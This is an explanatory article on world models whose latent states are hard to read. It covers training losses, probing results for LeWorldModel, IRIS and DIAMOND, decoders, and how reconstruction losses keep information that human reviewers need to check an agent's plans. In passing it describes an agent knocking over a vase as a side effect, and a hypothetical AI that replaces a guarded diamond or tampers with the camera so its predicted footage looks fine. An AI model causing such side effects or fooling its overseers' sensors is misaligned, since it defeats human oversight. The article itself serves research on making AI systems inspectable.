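# Keeping the latent states of world models decodable by constraints imposed during training

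## What is a latent world model, and why can it become unreadable?

A world model is the part of an AI agent that predicts the results of the agent's actions. It lets a robot compare several movements before making any, and lets a game-playing program look ahead without being given the rules. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to an early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which an extra module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. David Ha and Schmidhuber later made the idea influential in deep learning.

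A latent world model turns each observation, usually a camera image, into a latent state, which is a compressed vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers. It then predicts the next vector instead of the next image, which saves a great deal of computation. But the numbers have no fixed meaning, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether a door is open. To check an agent's plans, a person needs a way to convert the vector back into a picture or a named quantity. Depending on how the developers trained the model, this may be impossible because the vector no longer contains the necessary information.

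### From an observation to an action

Take a robot with a camera. At time $t$ the camera delivers an observation $x_t$, and a network called the encoder turns it into a latent state $z_t$. Many encoders also take in earlier observations and actions, since a single frame does not show how fast anything is moving. The dynamics model $f$ then predicts the next latent state from the current one and a possible action $a_t$:

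$$\hat{z}_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t)$$

The hat marks a prediction. Feeding each prediction back into $f$ with another action produces a rollout, a chain of predicted latent states. Small networks called heads may compute quantities from each state. A reward head predicts the immediate reward, and a value head predicts the total reward still to come. The planner uses the rollout and any predictions from the heads to choose an action.

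Agents use latent world models in different ways. LeWorldModel (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) is a small model trained from video without rewards. It receives a picture of the goal and encodes it as $z_g$. Its planner draws random action sequences, rolls each one out and measures the squared distance between the final predicted state and $z_g$. It keeps the best sequences, draws new ones near them and repeats. Because errors accumulate over a long rollout, the agent carries out only the first few actions of the best plan, then takes a new picture and plans again. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing agent, searches a tree of possible moves and scores the branches with its heads. DreamerV3 uses rollouts only during training, to train a policy network that then chooses actions directly from the latent state, without search.

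None of these planners uses a decoder, which maps a latent state back to an observation. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) gives the decoder two purposes, learning and interpretation. A decoder can change what the latent state contains when it is used for learning.

### Three training objectives

DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, learns by reconstruction. If $z_t$ stands for its whole latent state, including a memory of earlier steps, the loss at each step is

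$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln p(x_t \mid z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid z_t) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$$

Here $p(\cdot \mid z_t)$ is the probability that the model assigns, given only the latent state, to the true value of the observation $x_t$, the reward $r_t$ or the flag $c_t$ for whether the episode continues. The first term is the reconstruction loss, which grows when the decoder cannot rebuild the image. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ pulls the dynamics model's prediction towards the encoder's output, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ pulls the encoder's output towards the prediction. Hafner and colleagues switch off these two terms once they are small, so that training does not settle on latent states that are easy to predict because they contain very little information.

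MuZero has no such term. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it on

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^v(G_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\right] + w\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The index $k$ counts steps along a rollout, and $K$ was 5. At each step the model predicts a reward $r^k$, a value $v^k$ and a policy $p^k$, which gives a probability for each next action. The three $\ell$ terms penalise the gap between these predictions and their targets: the received reward $u$, the return $G$ (the final result in a board game) and the action probabilities $\pi$ produced by the tree search. The last term, with strength $w$, keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. The model takes observations as input but is never trained to predict them. Schrittwieser and colleagues write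 that the internal state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". MuZero still matched its predecessor AlphaZero, which was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi.

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts neither images nor rewards. Its target is the encoding of the next observation. LeWorldModel's loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

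The first is the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder computes from the real next frame. Minimizing this distance alone allows a useless solution called representation collapse. Because the encoder produces both the input and the target, it can map every image to the same vector, and the dynamics model then achieves zero error by repeating that vector.

SIGReg is meant to prevent collapse. It projects a batch of latent states $Z$ onto 1,024 random directions and uses a statistical test to measure how far each projection departs from a bell curve. A constant encoding fails this test badly. The weight $\lambda$, 0.1 by default, sets how much the result counts in the training loss. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) lists methods that other models use to avoid collapse, such as an asymmetric second encoder for the targets and penalties that keep the latent numbers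 varied and uncorrelated. *DINO-WM* (2024) avoids the problem by using a pretrained encoder and keeping it frozen.

A world model can avoid total collapse and still lose some information. SIGReg tests whether the latent states follow a bell curve, but variation in lighting or wall colour can produce that distribution as well as variation in anything important can. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) tries to prevent JEPA world models from selectively losing information about causal dynamics, a problem that, according to the paper, existing methods leave unsolved.

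### Value equivalence

There is a theory of what a model like MuZero may leave out. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the calculation that value-based planning repeats again and again, the Bellman update. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a number to every state, it is

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

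This update adds the reward $r$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$ to the discounted value $\gamma v(s')$ of the next state $s'$, where $\gamma$ is below 1, and averages over the actions that $\pi$ might choose and the states that might follow. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and functions, if every such update gives the same result in both, even if they predict different next states. Adding policies and functions to the sets excludes more models, and when all of them are included, only a perfect model of the environment remains.

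Planning does not need a perfect model. In a follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues require only that each policy have the same long-run value in the model as in the environment. Many different models can meet this requirement for every policy, and the best policy in any of them is also optimal in the environment. If the state has two parts, $x$ and $y$, and no policy's value depends on $y$, a model can give $y$ any behaviour and still support perfect planning. The same paper shows that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training loss is an upper bound on the error in this kind of equivalence.

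This allows a model to discard $y$ but doesn't force it to, and a network may well keep some of $y$ by accident. Real MuZero models also fall short of the theory. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) found in *What model does MuZero learn?* that the model's value predictions get worse as the policy being evaluated moves away from the one that collected the data. The prediction of $x$ is therefore least reliable for unusual plans, which are the kind a reviewer would most want to check.

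### The vase on the way to the door

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of an agent that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and, as a harmful side effect, will probably knock over a vase in its path. In a variant of this task, a robot earns reward only for reaching a door. A vase stands in its path, and in 90% of episodes the vase is intact when the robot arrives. If the broken pieces do not slow the robot down, the vase belongs to $y$. The encoder may then map "at the door, vase intact" and "at the door, vase broken" to the same latent state.

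From that point no decoder can help. A decoder is a function of the latent state, so it gives the same answer (or the same spread of answers, if it draws at random) in both cases, however large it is and however long somebody trains it. What the answer looks like depends on the decoder's loss. Take a pixel with brightness 1 when the vase is intact and 0 when it is broken. If the decoder outputs $d$, its average squared error is

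$$0.9\,(1-d)^2 + 0.1\,d^2$$

which is smallest at $d = 0.9$. Over the whole image the result is a vase that is 90% there, with a faint trace of the pieces, whether or not the robot has just broken it. The same effect explains the blur in many reconstructed images. As *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) sets out, the best guess under squared error is the average of all possible images, weighted by likelihood, and an average of valid images is often not a valid image.

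The blur at least makes the problem visible, whereas with absolute error in place of squared error, the best output is $d = 1$ and the decoder shows a sharp, intact vase every time. A decoder that generates one plausible image at random would show a broken vase in a tenth of cases, regardless of which vases are actually broken. A probe, a small network that predicts one quantity from the latent state, could predict "intact" every time and be right in 90% of episodes. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline. For this reason, *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) compares its probes with a control that has shuffled answers.

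In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the general problem a gap between task sufficiency and safety sufficiency. Two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in something that should determine the choice between safe actions.

### Constraints during training

Developers can use three kinds of constraint to keep such information in the latent state. Reconstruction penalises the model when a decoder cannot rebuild or predict the observation, so merging the two vases raises the training loss. Grounding trains all or part of the latent state to match named variables such as "vase upright". Structure divides the latent state into parts, such as one slot per object, so the vase can have its own slot.

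The alternative is to train a decoder after the world model is finished. *LePlanner* (2026) uses such a decoder only for diagnosis, and its controller chooses actions without it by minimising "a distance between vectors no one can look at". A decoder trained this way can recover a surprising amount of information from some models, including LeWorldModel, but it cannot recover information the encoder has discarded.

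### Why predicted states matter

Reviewing a plan requires reading its predicted latent states as well as the current one. All the candidate plans start from the same current state, in which the vase is intact. The breakage appears only partway through one of the rollouts, and the planner ranks plans by what it computes from the predicted states.

The actions may be no easier to judge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond by operating a building full of machinery. Many of its action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, but a person can look at the predicted camera footage and judge whether the outcome seems good. This requires readable predictions, and planning without them can be faster. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2, a robot planner that works entirely on latent states, takes 16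 seconds per action, while Cosmos takes four minutes. It also points out that a human operator cannot verify the state of a safety-critical system from a latent vector.

### Four separate questions

Even when a reviewer gets a decoded picture of each step in a plan, how useful the pictures are depends on four things that people often conflate.

Information can be decoded from a latent state only if it is present there. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call the full version of this condition "state sufficiency", meaning that two different states of the environment never share a latent state. The merged vase violates this condition. Probes are the usual test, but good results support sufficiency and don't prove it.

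A world model's predicted states are accurate if predicting the result of an action gives the same vector as carrying out the action and encoding the resulting camera image. A model that meets both this condition and state sufficiency is faithful. A model can easily meet one condition without the other. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used the true state as the latent state and added noise to the dynamics. Probes still scored perfectly because every encoded state contained the full true state, but the rollouts went wrong and the reward fell.

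The planner may not use everything the decoder shows. A latent state can contain the vase even if the vase has no effect on the plan. An agent can also perform well when its model's rollouts are poor. When the same researchers removed the reward, value and policy heads from TD-MPC2, a control agent, and planned on its dynamics model alone, performance from camera images dropped sharply in two of three tasks. The heads had been compensating for bad predictions, so pictures of those predictions would have explained little about why the agent succeeded.

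The observations may not show what matters. The machinery around the diamond could replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera. An accurate model would then predict footage of a diamond on its pedestal, and a perfect decoder would show that footage.

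## How much can be read when nothing is done during training?

A constraint on training is worth imposing only if it makes something readable that otherwise would not be. Judging that requires knowing how much researchers can extract from an ordinary world model after training. LeWorldModel is a useful test case because its loss contains no images, rewards or named variables, and several groups have examined its published weights.

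### Fitting and scoring a probe

A probe needs examples with known answers. Simulators supply them for free, since they keep the exact position of every object. Researchers freeze the encoder, run it on many frames, pair each latent state $z_i$ with the true value $y_i$ of some quantity, and fit a function from one to the other. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the latent numbers. Its weights $w$ and offset $b$ usually come from ridge regression, which minimises

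$$\sum_i (y_i - w^\top z_i - b)^2 + \alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The last term, with strength $\alpha$, keeps the weights small, which makes the probe less likely to fit accidental patterns. A nonlinear probe replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) gives typical sizes: 50,000 latent states for fitting, 5,000 for testing, and a two-layer network with 256 hidden units. If a linear probe works, the quantity varies along a fixed direction in the latent space. The information can also be present but mixed with other information in a way that only the nonlinear probe can separate.

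One common score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar y$ the average. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average, and negative for one that does worse. The other is Pearson's correlation $r$, which measures only whether predictions rise and fall with the truth. A probe can have a high $r$ and still be far off. For the agent's location in one task, Maes and colleagues report $r = 0.977$ for a linear probe on DINO-WM, with a squared error nearly twice that of guessing the average. An $r$ of 0.9 is also weaker than it sounds. It corresponds to an $R^2$ of at most 0.81, which leaves a typical error of more than 40% of the quantity's standard deviation.

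The choice of test data also affects a probe's score. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so if frames are split at random, almost every test frame has a close neighbour in the fitting data, and the probe can score well by memorising. *Frozen in a Frame* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) reported an $R^2$ of about 0.86 for velocity with a random split, but this apparent success disappeared when it split the data by whole episodes. A low score can also come from having too few labels. When *PhyLatent* (2026) probed LeWorldModel on a robot task, $R^2$ was 0.268 with 1% of the fitting data and 0.744 with all of it.

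### What LeWorldModel keeps

Maes and colleagues probed their model on several simulated tasks. In Push-T, a round agent pushes a T-shaped block across a table. In OGBench-Cube, a robot arm picks up a cube with its end-effector, the gripper at the tip of the arm. Their encoder compresses each frame to 192 numbers. The last column shows DINO-WM for comparison. Its frozen encoder, DINOv2, learned from about 124 million images.

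| Task | Quantity | LeWorldModel, linear $r$ | LeWorldModel, nonlinear $r$ | DINO-WM, nonlinear $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | Agent location | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Push-T | Block location | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Push-T | Block angle | 0.902 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| Cube | Block position | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Cube | End-effector position | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Cube | Joint positions | 0.706 | 0.742 | 0.870 |
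| Cube | End-effector yaw | 0.124 | 0.213 | 0.917 |
| Cube | Joint velocity | 0.095 | 0.386 | 0.852 |
| Cube | Block yaw | 0.062 | 0.164 | 0.304 |

Positions can be decoded from the latent states almost perfectly, although the loss doesn't include them. Angles and speeds on the robot task mostly can't be decoded well, so a person reading the latent states would know where the gripper is but not which way it has turned (its yaw).

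A low score can mean that the camera never showed the quantity, that the encoder discarded it, or that the latent state holds it in a form the probe cannot extract. The camera did show the gripper's yaw. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026) repeated the test with whole episodes held out and found $r \le 0.11$ for LeWorldModel, but 0.98 for a similar model whose training tied the latent state to the robot's physical state. DINOv2 reached only 0.50 in that test, which suggests some caution about the 0.917 in the table. Unlike the gripper's yaw, the cube's yaw may not be fully visible, because if the cube's faces all look alike, a quarter turn leaves the picture unchanged and no encoder could tell the two orientations apart.

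LeWorldModel's latent states lack velocity because it encodes one frame at a time. Without motion blur, a frame $x_t$ depends only on the configuration $q_t$, meaning where everything is. Zhang and colleagues give a short proof. If $x_t = g(q_t)$ for some rendering function $g$ and $z_t = E(x_t)$ for an encoder $E$, then $z_t = E(g(q_t))$, so two states with the same configuration and opposite velocities share a latent state, whatever the encoder. On LeWorldModel's published weights, linear velocity probes scored at or below chance in all four environments, while position probes reached an $R^2$ of about 0.94 to 0.98. Probes on three consecutive latent states did no better, even though three frames together show motion. Small errors in each encoded position may obscure the movement between frames.

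The proof also raises a question about DINO-WM's 0.852 for joint velocity, because DINOv2 takes single frames too. Either the arm's scripted movements let its speed be guessed from its pose, or some test frames had close neighbours in the fitting data.

A world model can also hold and use information even when a probe finds little of it. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot finger pushing objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. Before probing any world model, they trained a separate network on the raw observations to measure how much of each property it could recover. When objects glided freely, that network recovered drag almost exactly, while a linear probe on the world model's latent states did clearly worse. Yet as drag increased, the model's predicted glide distance fell at 1.04 times the true rate. This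 complicates oversight, because a reviewer's probe would partly miss a property that the model's predictions depend on.

Models with equally high probe scores can still differ in task performance. In TwoRoom, a simple navigation task, a linear probe recovers the agent's position equally well from LeWorldModel and from PLDM, an older JEPA ($r = 0.996$ for both), but PLDM reaches the goal more often.

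### IRIS and DIAMOND

Zhang (2026) probed two world models that play Atari games in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*. IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 512 and predicts the next tokens with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. DIAMOND generates the next frame by gradually removing noise from a random image. Neither model was supervised with named variables, but both learned to produce observations, so unlike LeWorldModel, they are not an unconstrained baseline.

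Zhang took 10,000 frames per game and read the true values from the console's memory. In Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, the best linear probes gave these $R^2$ values, with nonlinear probes in brackets:

| Model | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 (0.91) | 0.58 (0.59) | 0.999 (0.999) | 1.000 (1.000) |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 (0.91) | 0.57 (0.63) | 1.000 (0.999) | 1.000 (1.000) |
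| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

In the last row, the near-perfect values for the paddle and the score show that the models kept this information, but not that they organised it, because a linear probe can read both straight from the pixels. Only the ball result is evidence that the models organised information. Its $R^2$ of 0.58 still leaves a typical error of about 65% of the standard deviation of the ball's vertical position, which is too large to tell whether the paddle will meet the ball. In Pong, which has a plainer screen, linear probes tracked the ball with an $R^2$ of at least 0.95.

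Results also depend on the layer probed. In IRIS, every transformer layer gave about the same score for the ball's horizontal position. In DIAMOND, the score was negative in the early layers and peaked at the narrow middle of the network. In one later layer, a linear probe scored −0.27 and a nonlinear probe scored 0.91, so someone who tried only the linear probe would wrongly conclude that the layer didn't encode the ball's position.

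To test whether IRIS uses this information, Zhang changed it. If $\hat{w}$ is the direction found by a linear probe, scaled to length 1, the intervention replaces a hidden state $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\hat{w}$$

where $\alpha$ now sets the size of the shift. Zhang then measured how much the predicted probabilities of the next tokens changed. Larger shifts produced larger changes, with a correlation of about 0.97, and a shift along the paddle direction had roughly 16 times the effect of an equal shift along a ball direction. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations. The evidence is suggestive, but a large enough push in almost any direction should disturb a network's output. A stronger test would compare random directions of the same length and check that the ball in the predicted frame actually moves the way the probe says it should.

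### Turning latent states into pictures

A post-hoc decoder shows the whole scene, whereas a probe tests for one chosen property. Maes and colleagues trained a small transformer to expand LeWorldModel's latent vector of 192 numbers into an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The transformer has 196 learned queries, one for each square patch of the image, and each query uses the latent vector to fill in its patch. Training reduces the pixel error.

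The usual measure of picture quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which for brightness between 0 and 1 is

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{mean squared error}}$$

in decibels (dB). Another is structural similarity, or SSIM, which compares local patterns and has a maximum of 1. For TwoRoom, *LePlanner* reports 54.8 dB and an SSIM of 0.9991 on held-out episodes, with an error 324 times smaller than that of always showing the average frame. Push-T was much harder. The error was 7.1 times smaller than the average frame's when test frames came from the same episodes as training frames, and only 3.7 times smaller on fresh ones. The resulting pictures show where the block is and roughly how it lies, but not fine texture. *LePlanner* has no decoders for the robot arm tasks. In the pictures that Maes and colleagues decoded from OGBench-Cube, the layout and the cube's movement survive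 while the gripper's angle gets lost, in line with the probes.

Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) report better scores for Push-T in *Mind the Gap*, with 36.89 dB and an SSIM of 0.9913 from encoded frames, and 33.08 dB and 0.9834 from predicted latent states. However, they also trained their decoder on predicted states, with the real future frame as the target. This teaches the decoder to turn a slightly wrong prediction into a picture of what really happened, which is useful for making figures but hides the errors that a reviewer needs to see.

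Scores for a whole image barely reflect errors on small objects. *LePlanner*'s error figures imply that a decoder that always outputs the average Push-T frame would score about 23 dB. If a vase covers 0.5% of a frame and differs from the background by 0.3 in brightness, a decoder that draws everything else perfectly but leaves out the vase has a mean squared error of $0.005 \times 0.3^2 = 0.00045$, or about 33 dB. This is as good as the scores above for images decoded from predicted states.

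*LePlanner* distinguishes a bad decoder from a bad world model by placing three pictures side by side: the real frame, the same frame after encoding and decoding, and the decoded prediction. Any difference between the first two arises before the dynamics model is used, so only the further difference between the second and third counts as rollout error.

### Detail that the decoder invents

A decoder learns what scenes usually look like as well as how to read the latent state, so it can fill in details that the latent state lacks. In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026) added distractors to six robot tasks, such as two grey boxes that wobble without affecting anything. Averaged over the tasks, linear probes for the distractors' positions had an $R^2$ of about 0 in both LeWorldModel and the researchers' own JEPA, LeWAM, compared with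 0.73 in a model built on image reconstruction.

The researchers then trained a decoder on the frozen LeWAM. In a task where the robot lifts an object, some decoded frames lacked the boxes and others showed them in the wrong place. Hegde and colleagues attributed the misplaced boxes to "the decoder hallucinating". That fits the probe results. Every training frame contained boxes, so the decoder could learn that they exist without being able to tell where they are. The researchers did not test this explanation separately, and a linear probe cannot rule out that the positions are encoded nonlinearly. Either way, a reviewer would see a solid grey box where there was none, with no sign that this part of the picture was less reliable than the rest.

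*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) shows how to find such gaps without relying on a decoder. The test is to edit a detail in a sharp image and check whether its low-resolution version changes. In one case, intact and damaged buildings gave nearly the same low-resolution image, so no decoder could determine from it whether the buildings were damaged. In another, removing a group of houses left a visible difference, which a decoder consistent with its input would have to show. The same test would work on a world model in simulation, by rendering the vase both whole and broken, encoding both frames, and comparing the vectors.

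### What a constraint would have to add

In simple simulated scenes, the positions of task objects can already be decoded almost as well as possible without a constraint. To be worth adding, a constraint has to improve the decoding of things that the camera shows but the unconstrained model loses, such as the gripper's yaw or the grey boxes. Losing objects that play no part in the task matters because somebody looking for side effects needs to see them.

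Comparisons between models trained with and without a constraint should use the same probe, number of labels and held-out episodes. They should also report each quantity separately, because an overall score doesn't show which quantities improved. In *PhyLatent*, training a JEPA with physical targets raised the overall $R^2$ on the cube task from 0.744 to 0.874, but nearly all of the gain was in the gripper's pose, which rose from 0.654 to 0.982, while the cube's pose rose only from 0.779 to 0.789. The constraint also reduced the data needed to fit the probe. With 5% of the fitting data, the probe scored 0.836, higher than LeWorldModel's probe with all of it.

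Giving the encoder more information is not enough to make a property decodable. In the pushing experiments by Tan and colleagues, a probe for object stiffness scored about 0 on a model that received touch readings as input, and 0.43 on a model that had to predict those readings without receiving them as input.

Any improvement in decodability also has to carry over to predicted latent states, without reducing performance more than developers will accept. When Maes and colleagues added a reconstruction loss to LeWorldModel, its success rate on Push-T fell.

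## What does a reconstruction loss force the latent state to keep?

A developer who adds a reconstruction loss trains a decoder $D$ together with the world model. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{main}}$ is the loss that the model would have anyway, the total becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{main}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}(x_p - \hat{x}_p)^2, \qquad \hat{x} = D(z)$$

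Here $p$ runs over the $N$ pixels of the image, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction counts against everything else. Training adjusts each network weight according to the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in that weight. For the encoder's weights $\phi$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \phi} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{main}}}{\partial \phi} + \lambda\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}}{\partial \hat{x}}\,\frac{\partial \hat{x}}{\partial z}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial \phi}$$

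The second term propagates back through the decoder into the encoder. Suppose the encoder gives the intact and the broken vase nearly the same latent state. The decoder then reconstructs both wrongly, and the gradient pushes the states apart because the decoder could then reconstruct the vases differently.

### Blocking the gradient

Developers can cut this path with a stop-gradient operation, which passes the latent state to the decoder unchanged but treats it as a constant when computing gradients. The second term is then zero for every value of $\lambda$. The decoder still learns to reconstruct observations, but it doesn't affect what the encoder keeps. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026), a version of Dreamer without reconstruction, has a decoder of this kind for visualisation, and so does *WoMAP* (2025), a world model for robots that search for objects. Such a decoder is equivalent to a post-hoc one,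 even though it learns at the same time as the world model. A model described as "trained with a decoder" may therefore have no constraint that keeps its latent state decodable.

A larger decoder doesn't make up for the lack of a reconstruction gradient to the encoder. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) tested decoders on frozen encoders with images from LIBERO, a set of robot tasks. For LeWorldModel, a 12-layer decoder produced poor images, and a 24-layer decoder still blurred or distorted parts of the robot and the objects.

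Letting the image reconstruction gradient shape the latent state can greatly affect the agent's performance. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) reports that stopping this gradient lowered DreamerV2's performance on 51 of 55 Atari games.

### Decoding the present or the future

DreamerV3 decodes $x_t$ from a latent state computed with $x_t$ as an input, so the reconstruction loss trains the model to copy the frame through a state of limited capacity. This encourages the state to record where a ball is, but not which way it is moving, since the current frame looks the same either way. The decoder is also trained only on encoded states. Predicted states are linked to images indirectly, through the loss term that pulls them towards the encoder's output.

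The alternative is to roll the model forward $k$ steps and decode the result:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \ell\left(x_{t+k},\, D(\hat{z}^{(k)}_{t+k})\right), \qquad \hat{z}^{(0)}_t = z_t$$

The superscript counts applications of the dynamics model, and $\ell$ is the error for one image. The gradient now passes through the decoder, through $k$ applications of the dynamics model, and into the encoder. For the loss to be low, $z_t$ has to contain whatever determines the next $K$ frames, including speeds, provided that the encoder receives enough frames to work them out. The dynamics model also has to carry forward information about objects that never affect the reward. If the robot breaks the vase at step 3, the third predicted state has to encode that the vase is broken, or the loss goes up.

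*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes this change to MuZero and concludes that it made the model more faithful to the environment but left performance relatively unchanged. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) uses a one-step version, in which a decoder predicts the next observation from a joint encoding of the current state and action.

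Training a model to predict future frames, unlike training it to reconstruct the current one, can produce blurry averages when the future is uncertain. If nothing in the latent state determines which way a ghost in Ms. Pacman will turn, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error shows a faint ghost in each corridor. *Frozen Flows Forget* (2026) calls this blurring a long-standing problem of models that learn to predict pixels. A smudge in a predicted frame may therefore mean either that the model has lost an object or that it is rightly uncertain where the object will be.

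### What pixel error rewards

Both versions of the loss are computed over pixels, so an important object can have little effect on them if it is very small. The table gives the mean squared error for some mistakes a decoder might make on a frame of 96 by 96 pixels (9,216 in all) with brightness from 0 to 1.

| Mistake | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| The whole frame is too bright by 0.03 | 0.0009 |
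| A four-pixel ball of maximum contrast is missing | 0.0004 |
| The same ball is fully drawn, but in the wrong place | 0.0009 |

Leaving the ball out of the reconstruction adds less than half as much to the loss as a brightness error that most people would not notice. Drawing the ball in the wrong place adds twice as much as leaving it out, so a decoder that can't recover the ball's position from the latent state gets a lower loss by leaving the ball almost entirely out.

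Partial knowledge hardly helps either. Suppose the latent state narrows the ball down to one of $m$ equally likely places that don't overlap. The best output is a ball of brightness $1/m$ in each place, and the error is

$$\frac{4}{9216}\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

With ten possible places, this error is only a tenth less than the error from drawing no ball. The loss falls very little until the encoder locates the ball almost exactly, so the ball is hard to learn. Ignoring it also adds little to the loss.

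Rare events affect the loss even less. The vase that covers 0.5% of the frame, as in the earlier example, adds 0.00045 to the loss when the decoder leaves it out. If the vase disappears from view only when it breaks, in a tenth of episodes, an encoder that gives both cases the same latent state adds an average of $0.00045 \times 0.1 \times 0.9$, or about 0.00004. This is less than a twentieth of what the brightness error adds.

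A model with unlimited capacity and training time would eliminate all these errors, however small. Real models eliminate only some of them, and *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) gives a theory of which are reduced first. The paper analyses a linear encoder and decoder with $K$ latent numbers. If reconstruction is the only objective, the best solution is principal component analysis, which keeps the $K$ directions along which the pixels vary most and discards the rest. This preserves little information about a ball that can appear anywhere, because the ball's small variance is spread over very many directions. Deep networks can represent its position more compactly, but the paper shows that they too first learn the directions of high variance.

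They also trained an image classifier on small photographs reduced to the directions that explain 90% of pixel variance, and it reached 45% accuracy. A classifier restricted to the directions with the least variance, which together explain only 20% of it, reached 55%. The conflict between reconstruction and classification was much weaker for images without backgrounds, so it may be less of a problem in simple games than for a robot in a kitchen.

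World models show the same pattern. *Dreaming* (2020) calls it "object vanishing" and attributes it to how little small objects add to the pixel error. In *Representing Positional Information in Generative World Models for Object Manipulation* (2024), Ferraro, Mazzaglia and colleagues varied the size of a target that a simulated arm had to reach. When the target was less than 5 pixels across, Dreamer struggled to represent its position and to reach it with the arm. Giving the target as coordinates didn't help, since three numbers count for about as much in the loss as a single coloured pixel.

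Whether a reconstruction includes an object depends on the capacity of the latent state as well as the object's size. In Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers resources and fights monsters, DreamerV3's worst reconstructions lacked diamonds and arrows. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (Burchi and Timofte, 2025) replaced DreamerV3's single compressed vector with a 4 by 4 grid of latent vectors, which keeps track of where things are in the image. Even the worst reconstructions were then nearly perfect, with errors mostly in textures and the direction the player faced. The new model still learned by reconstruction, so at least some of the objects were missing from DreamerV3's reconstructions because its latent state couldn't hold them.

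Pixel error also makes the encoder keep large features that don't matter to the task, such as a moving background or the wobbling grey boxes that LeWorldModel lost. Developers usually regard this as waste. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares reconstruction with predicting encodings in a linear setting. It finds reconstruction preferable when irrelevant features are weak, and predicting encodings preferable when they are strong. "Irrelevant" here means irrelevant to the task, so the vase counts as an irrelevant feature too.

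### Changing what the loss rewards

The simplest remedy is to give important pixels more weight. Ferraro and colleagues raised the weight on the target's pixels until Dreamer reconstructed the target and learned the task, but they warn that this weight may need extensive tuning for each new environment.

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, avoid part of this problem by averaging over the object instead of the frame. A segmentation model produces a mask, the set $B$ of the $|B|$ pixels that show the ball. Whenever the ball is visible, training adds the term

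$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ball}} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p \in B}(x_p - \hat{x}_p)^2$$

A missing ball of maximum contrast now gives an error of 1, whatever the ball's size. With a weight of 0.1, this error adds 0.1 to the loss, about 230 times the ball's share of the mean error over a 96 by 96 frame.

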